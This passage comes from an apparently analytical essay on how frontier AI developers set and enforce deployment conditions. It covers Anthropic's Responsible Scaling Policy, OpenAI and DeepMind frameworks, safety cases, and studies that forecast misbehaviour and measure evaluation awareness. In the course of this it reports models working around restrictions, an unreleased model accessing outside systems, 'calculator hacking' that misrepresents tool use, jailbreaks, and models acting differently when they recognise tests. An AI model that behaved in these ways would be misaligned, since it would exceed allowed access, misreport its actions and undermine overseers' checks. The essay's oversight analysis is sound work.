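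This has most of the six parts of a checkable condition: a quantity, a rate, a source of data, a responsible person and a deadline. The weak points are the definition and the consequence. A jailbreak counts only if it leaves the model's abilities largely intact, and Anthropic admitted that this is often hard to tell. The company also described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments, and the one-day-in-five figure was a forecast that did not oblige the company to do anything in particular if it proved wrong. Version 2.2 had required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. For this, the safeguards report gives a list of things to monitor, most of them without a number.

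### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High may not be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In biology, as METR quotes the framework, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

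Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model without mitigations might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 has levels for misuse, for automating machine-learning research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it provides help that would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This wording is closer to a measure of risk than OpenAI's, because it refers to the harm as well as the ability. It is also harder to test, since someone has to estimate how many attacks would follow.

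Both companies do their main check before release and then rely largely on new tests and new judgements. METR lists both among the nine developers whose policies address when or how often to evaluate models, and finds that such policies typically include evaluation after deployment. But a new capability test would not detect a rise in the hypothetical agent's workarounds, since the agent could work around restrictions more often without becoming more capable.

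The companies also differ in how clearly they say who decides. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one document on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then advises the leadership on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leadership can reject the advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives.

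Neither framework is finished. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. After an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. This response is good evidence that a developer can act quickly even when doing so significantly sets back its own work. It is weaker evidence for written commitments, since OpenAI was rewriting its rules at the same time.

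### How specific the commitments are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to do. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations and a reason.

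The study separates indicators of risk from indicators of control. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model has become, such as its score in an uplift trial. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of whether the protections work, such as the share of attacks that a classifier blocks. Each needs its own threshold, and a framework should pair them, so that when the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another. With Anthropic's figures, a condition could be that if a model improves novices' plans by more than 2.8 times, effective public jailbreaks must be available on no more than one day in ten. The developer would then have to show why that level of control keeps the remaining risk tolerable, and pause if it could not reach that level.

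The distinction matters most after release. The risk indicator may stay the same for months while attackers learn to defeat the safeguard, and a framework with only a capability threshold would not require anyone to respond.

Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Continuous monitoring falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important actions, including pausing development.

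The scores should be read with care because they record whether a commitment is present in the document, not how good it is, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also compare a young industry with others that have had decades of practice. But inexperience does not explain all of the gap. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, and also 54% in risk treatment. Developers could therefore write much firmer conditions today by adopting one another's practices.

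A later assessment, the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, found that companies' safety frameworks had become more detailed but not much firmer. Seven experts graded nine companies, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C for their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the leading companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear authority to decide. It advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make theirs measurable.

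Quantitative thresholds alone would not be enough. In December 2025 METR named xAI as one of two developers whose policies relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Seven months later the index judged xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding, because no procedure linked a breach to a deployment decision.

### Promises that their author can rewrite

People who favor a regulator object that developers can rewrite such promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical article from around the time of the Opus 4 release, stressed that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. Anthropic's policy changed between the first and last of its early versions, which gives the objection some support.

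| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between tests | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | Every fourfold rise, or 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| Safety margin | A sixfold buffer in effective compute, as a target | Informal forecasts of further improvement |
| Autonomous replication | 50% success on listed tasks leads to ASL-3 | A checkpoint leads to more tests and preparation |
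| Next safety level | Define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Reconsider the list of thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards |
| Logs for ASL-3 models | Keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days | Keep logs as necessary |

Most of these changes replaced a number or a fixed duty with a judgement. Anthropic gave reasons for many of them, and some are persuasive. For instance, it found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. But the history of that rule is awkward, because Anthropic doubled the interval after disclosing in a first-year review that it had finished one round of tests three days late (update log, Anthropic, 2026).

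Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in the month the standard first applied to a released model. It excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the threats ASL-3 addresses did not warrant protection against the wider group. That may be right, but nobody outside the company had to agree before the change took effect.

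A developer also interprets its own words. ASL-3 called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic conceded in its safeguards report that this phrase had several reasonable readings, and chose to read it as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. A regulator might have chosen the same reading, but without a commercial interest in launching the product.

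Defenders reply that publishing conditions makes it harder for a developer to back away from them. Anthropic committed to publishing each new version before it took effect and to logging the differences, which is why critics can draw up a table like the one above. Once a company has made a public promise, it has to explain any weakening of it and may lose the trust of staff, customers and officials. The three-day delay supports this reply as well as the objection. Anthropic had a breach to disclose only because the interval was written down, and its admission let outsiders judge the new rule against the old one.

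Fear of damage to their reputations has not stopped developers from weakening their most expensive promise, the pledge to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous level. The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this pledge, and some had made it depend on what competitors did. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, retreated further from the pause commitment, and reviewers for the institute's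 index complained of a "moving goalpost". They still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies, so the damage to its reputation was limited.

Publication seems better at exposing a retreat than at preventing one. A law that penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks would discourage breaches, but a company could still revise its framework first. Developers could address this themselves by giving up some control over revisions. They might let a stricter rule take effect at once but require an outside body's consent to a looser one, or apply a looser rule only to models they have not yet begun to train. Either arrangement would keep the speed that makes developers good authors of conditions, while making it harder for them to relax a condition because a finished model has failed to meet it.

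## The case against fixing thresholds in advance

A condition that is hard to loosen is useful only if it was right in the first place. When Anthropic wrote its first thresholds in September 2023, language models were little more than chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out long tasks unsupervised, and each new ability had brought new risks. Some of the company's early guesses turned out to be wrong. After a year, for example, Anthropic concluded that the level of autonomous replication it had first chosen as a threshold did not require ASL-3 protections. It had also left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, planning to define them as the risks became clearer, but eventually gave up on doing so.

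A badly placed threshold can also do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, argues this in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He worries that the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on the theft of model weights and neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. The higher thresholds worried him more. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, its policy would have required a pause or a drastic slowdown, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that no model had. Karnofsky does not think they made an unreasonable call, but on his account the severe consequence was starting to distort the evidence that was supposed to trigger it. He would rather have a developer describe the current risk, whatever it is, and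 defend its decisions on that basis.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic adopted this approach in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. It has amended the policy four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The gap between the two widens as models become more dangerous.

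| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |
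| Plausibly carry out sabotage in a sensitive setting where people rely on it heavily | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on safeguards | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

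Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column alone. Instead it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated, non-binding goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its rewards programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of rewards programmes it had run between April and September. That is a more specific promise than most in the industry, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

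Risk reports now serve much of the purpose that the thresholds used to serve. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that they pose significantly more risk than the models in an earlier report, either from misalignment in sensitive settings or from automated research. Any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model significantly raises either of those risks.

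In each report Anthropic must explain which catastrophic risks it examined, what its tests showed, which protections were in place and how well they worked. For each risk it assesses what remains after those protections, and discusses whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets the matching recommendation for the industry. It must say why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also review the protections it has changed, the models it deployed internally between reports and the goals it missed. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high risk and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous too, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report in which that defence plays a major part.

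The reports also create a weak condition, because Anthropic undertakes either to keep each safeguard it describes in them or to report the change. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The public might otherwise never have heard about this serious lapse, but it still learned of it late. A required monthly check that the classifiers were running on all traffic could have exposed the gap much sooner.

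Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether the omissions were justified.

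### Whether the tests are too ambiguous

Anthropic had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and to be able to show this to governments and competitors. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

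The research threshold had the same problem. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

All this is good evidence that the thresholds failed as public alarms, but much weaker evidence against using them to trigger protections. With Claude Opus 4, doubt about whether the model had crossed a threshold was enough to trigger them. Ambiguity becomes a serious obstacle when the consequence is so burdensome that a company will not accept it while in doubt. Anthropic responded by removing the consequence. It could instead have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff supports that remedy at least as well.

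A fresh argument also has to rely on the same tests. If they cannot show which side of a threshold a model is on, they cannot support a confident estimate of its risk either. Without a threshold, the developer has more room to interpret doubtful results in its own favour. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

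### Whether one developer's pause lowers the risk

The other argument would hold even if the tests were perfect. Total risk depends on every developer at the frontier. If a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic also could not have met some of the old requirements alone, however much it spent. It cites the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

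How much a pause achieves depends on whether other models have the same ability. Withdrawing a model changes little if three others would help an attacker equally well. If it is the only one that can help, withdrawing it removes the danger until a competitor catches up, and that time may be useful for building defences. The exception for rivals in version 2.2 allowed for this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, and he thought in April that it was arguably in the lead.

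Anthropic has kept part of the old rule in an appendix. If it has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence is hard to get because developers rarely know what their rivals are training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for the company's share offering as confirming that it will not slow down unilaterally.

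The collective-action argument is strong against a promise to halt development for years, but weak against most conditions on deployment. If the hypothetical agent's workarounds rose sharply, the developer could cap its tasks for a month while engineers found out why. That would cost some revenue but would not let a competitor take the lead. The same is true of reporting incidents, auditing logs and fixing jailbreaks by a deadline. Amodei himself argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

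### A doubled rate of progress

The policy still contains one numerical threshold, which covers automated research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

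Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A doubled rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the effort may not produce twice the progress.

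METR has now tried to check this from outside the company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data. Its main result, as reported by AP (2026), was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and says AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. With the policy's ninefold yearly baseline, that range would mean a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. The best outside estimate is therefore almost exactly at the threshold, but the range is wide enough that the company could be well below it or far above it.

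People who looked at much the same evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself from the public version, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it. The company's own wording changed within days. Early in November it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. In an amendment the next day, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected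 future models and its overall rate of progress.

An outsider can check the trigger roughly, but only with Anthropic's cooperation, and cannot publish much of the evidence behind the conclusion. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The words "expect" and "plausible" in the trigger's definition leave the decision with Anthropic, which has changed the definition twice since February. In July it excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. It argued, reasonably, that such a trend might not accelerate, but it made the change a week before the date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold.

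Meeting the threshold also has modest consequences. It commits Anthropic to the plans in the last row of the table, but it does not require a pause unless one of the conditions about competitors applies. It is unclear whether outside review is now compulsory, because the policy requires it when a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic's determination rests on models it has yet to build.

### Whether Anthropic broke its promises

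Karnofsky defends the new policy by arguing that the old one worked when it set a hard target that staff could reach. He credits it with jailbreak protections that Anthropic would not otherwise have built, because many teams had to cooperate and the policy gave them a common goal. The requirements for the higher levels were too far out of reach to have this effect. He expects public goals to motivate people through embarrassment and poor performance reviews. Mowshowitz replies that a company that misses an aspiration has little to fear, and that public anger over broken commitments had enforced the old ones. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text stops a company from publishing perfunctory reports. He relies on outsiders to compare them, which will work only for companies that care about the comparison.

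Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first hostile to the policy but became more favourable. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their commitments too without matching Anthropic's transparency. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they believe that keeping the promise and then using its escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the policy's coverage of internal models and note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

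The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic still evaluates its own work. Karnofsky replies that outside review is new and risky, because a company that can't discuss the evidence publicly has little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer. Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint by strengthening the Trust's role in April and by giving METR access to its data before any rule required it. It has not adopted two easier suggestions, to set minimum staffing for its safety goals and to require board approval for every model above a set level of ability.

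Mowshowitz makes the harshest charge, arguing that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause and that the company benefited from their trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz accepts that the old policy was unworkable and credits Anthropic with admitting this before a model forced it to. But he wants the company to stop using the word "commitment" and say what it intends.

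Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that people should ask whether a change is good before objecting that the policy changed. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that the early text and many staff made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. But he maintains that Anthropic follows whatever policy is in force. His reading is probably the fairest, but a policy the company can revise is the problem for anyone who wants a test finding to bind after release. A customer or regulator relying on a condition needs to know that it will still apply when it becomes hard to meet.

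### Safety cases that name their own indicators

A developer can commit in advance to when it must make a new argument that its system is safe, while staying free to choose the argument. This method comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They break a main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. Anthropic's August risk report already comes close to this and lists ways its claims might be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. But listing a weakness does not oblige anyone to act when it grows.

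UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, fills that gap with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the case depends on a car detecting pedestrians reliably, the maker might count missed detections per million kilometres. A rate above the threshold would undermine the claim even if the car had hit nobody, and the maker would have to correct the car or the argument. Under the standard, the maker chooses the thresholds and must justify them.

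*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposes using the same method for advanced models. Software would link each claim to its indicators and flag the parts of the argument that new data called into question, so the developer could revise them without starting again. The paper works through an example on offensive cyber abilities.

For the hypothetical agent, part of such a case might look like this, with invented values.

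| Claim | Indicator | Value that forces a revision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works around a restriction at most once in 10,000 tasks | Confirmed workarounds in a weekly random sample of 100,000 tasks | More than 15 |
| The detector finds nearly all workarounds | Share of planted workarounds it finds | Below 95% |
| The agent behaves in use as it did in tests | Share of test runs in which it remarks that it is being tested | Above 2% |

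An agent exactly at the claimed rate would average 10 workarounds per weekly sample and exceed 15 by chance about one week in 20. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer might have 14 days to publish a revised argument, and the agent would be limited to 100,000 tasks a day until an outside reviewer accepts the revision.

This answers much of the complaint about ambiguity, because showing that a claim has lost its support takes far less evidence than proving that a model is dangerous, and an indicator only has to do the former. The response can also cost the developer much less than a pause, so the developer has less reason to resist it and less to fear from competitors.

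The outside reviewer is essential, because a developer that judged its own revisions could explain away every breach or choose values it would never reach. Incident counts are not a useful indicator where the first incident could be a disaster, as with biological weapons. In such cases the developer would have to watch for earlier signs, such as successful jailbreaks, and keep its limits on access in place even when no indicator has changed.

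## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

The three views rest on different degrees of trust in tests. If a model's behaviour before release were a good guide to its behaviour afterwards, a regulator could write the tested rate into a licence and hold the developer to it. If not, a fixed limit would often be wrong, and developers would do better to revise their arguments as evidence came in from real use. Test results can differ from behaviour in use because users make requests the testers did not think of and connect the model to tools the testers did not have. Some behaviour is also too rare to appear in a few thousand trials, and a model may recognise a test and act differently.

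### Forecasts from real conversations

Testers usually write their own prompts or collect ones that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are good for finding faults but give little idea of how often the faults will occur in use, since they are deliberately unlike most of what users type. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so the prompts can also leave large gaps.

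In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried using real conversations instead. They take a conversation someone had with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A second AI model with fixed instructions, the grader, checks the reply for one kind of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks a sample of its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

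They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecasts generally fell within two to five times the observed rate. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
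| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exact, but the forecast for emotional reliance predicted a slight improvement when the real rate rose two and a half times. The forecasts were too low for six of the nine kinds of prohibited content and too high for two. Low forecasts are more dangerous because they can make a model look ready for release when it is not.

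The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. When the rate for some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13. Three of their six failures concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so a condition that relied on that test would never have triggered even though the real rate changed by a factor of up to 18.

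For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, which was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, and nine of the 20 changed by a factor of less than 1.5. Among the other 11, which changed more, the simulation was closer for eight. Deployment conditions are meant to catch these larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which rates will change that much.

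A regulator deciding on the release of GPT-5.4 would have had only the forecasts that the team registered on 6 March 2026, before release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat the older tests by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13), while the April ones did (p = 0.006). After the team corrected two errors in the comparison, the result was borderline (p = 0.047).

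Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The method could still identify which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI cautions that people who volunteer their chats may not raise the same sensitive subjects as other users. An independent tester could still use such a collection for a rough check on a developer's forecast without the developer's logs.

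### Tools and settings

The copy of ChatGPT used for testing affected the accuracy of the forecasts more than what users asked. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The requests were then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the test environment. That environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

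The least accurate actual forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. It suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT. If a regulator had set a limit of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the model would have appeared to meet it before release and been in breach within weeks.

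Agents are harder to test in this way because they change the systems they work on. A single task can involve hundreds of commands, and a developer cannot test an unreleased model on live systems because of the damage it might do. The OpenAI team instead had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The basic version of the imitation was easy to detect. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

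This is encouraging for internal use, where the developer holds all that material, but it will rarely have as much information about a customer's systems. The ChatGPT forecasts don't provide that evidence, because the team excluded business accounts, Codex and software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. There is therefore very little evidence of this kind so far about how the hypothetical agent would behave when customers use it.

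Settings also change after release. The typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single model's life than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept updating the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. An initially accurate forecast may therefore be wrong by the fourth month.

### Behaviour too rare for the test

An agent that works around a restriction once in 10,000 tasks will probably not do so in a test of 3,000 tasks. More testing helps, but developers can't run as many tests as users run tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looked for a warning that appears before the behaviour does.

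A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or by calculating it from the model's word probabilities. It is very low for most queries, but the highest value in a batch tends to rise as the batch grows, because a larger batch is more likely to include an unusually effective query. The rise is regular enough that the researchers can measure it in a small batch and extrapolate to a large one.

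To do this they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the most effective queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score increases. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They can then calculate the score that only one query in *n* would exceed:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, so ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

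Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most effective query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective in 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase, the most effective query in 100,000 would succeed about once in 60 tries. Yet a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

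The main experiment covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

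Those figures mostly concern the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Such predictions are useful as an early warning, but too uncertain to be the only evidence for a release.

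The researchers extended their forecasts to at most 1,000 times the size of the test. For an agent tested on 3,000 tasks, this would cover the first three days of use. They also assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. The method also needs an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating this for an agent may require running the same long task hundreds of times.

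Tests built from real conversations can also miss rare failures. In the GPT-5.4 study, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour covered about 700,000 replies and could reliably detect only those that occurred more than about once in 35,000. At a million tasks a day, the agent could misbehave in a new way nearly 30 times a day and stay below that rate. Williams and colleagues accept that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

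### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If an agent respects restrictions only when it detects signs of being checked, 3,000 test tasks without a violation give no information about its behaviour in use. The OpenAI team measured this ability in GPT-5.2 by showing a separate copy of the model the full record of a session and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the sessions in each group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution".

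The team also looked for signs that the model was thinking about tests unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test sessions, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might oversee or grade it in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues note that two 2025 studies, one by Needham and colleagues and one by Schoen and colleagues, found similar results. When GPT-5.2 replied to replayed conversations, all three measures stayed within 2.6 times their level in real use, which is a strong argument for testing with replayed conversations.

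OpenAI stated in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, though a model that recognises a test may still behave normally in it. In the later study, monitors also more often judged that reasoning about being tested had affected the model's decisions in conventional alignment tests than in replayed conversations. The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker, and a deployment condition would need to allow for that uncertainty.

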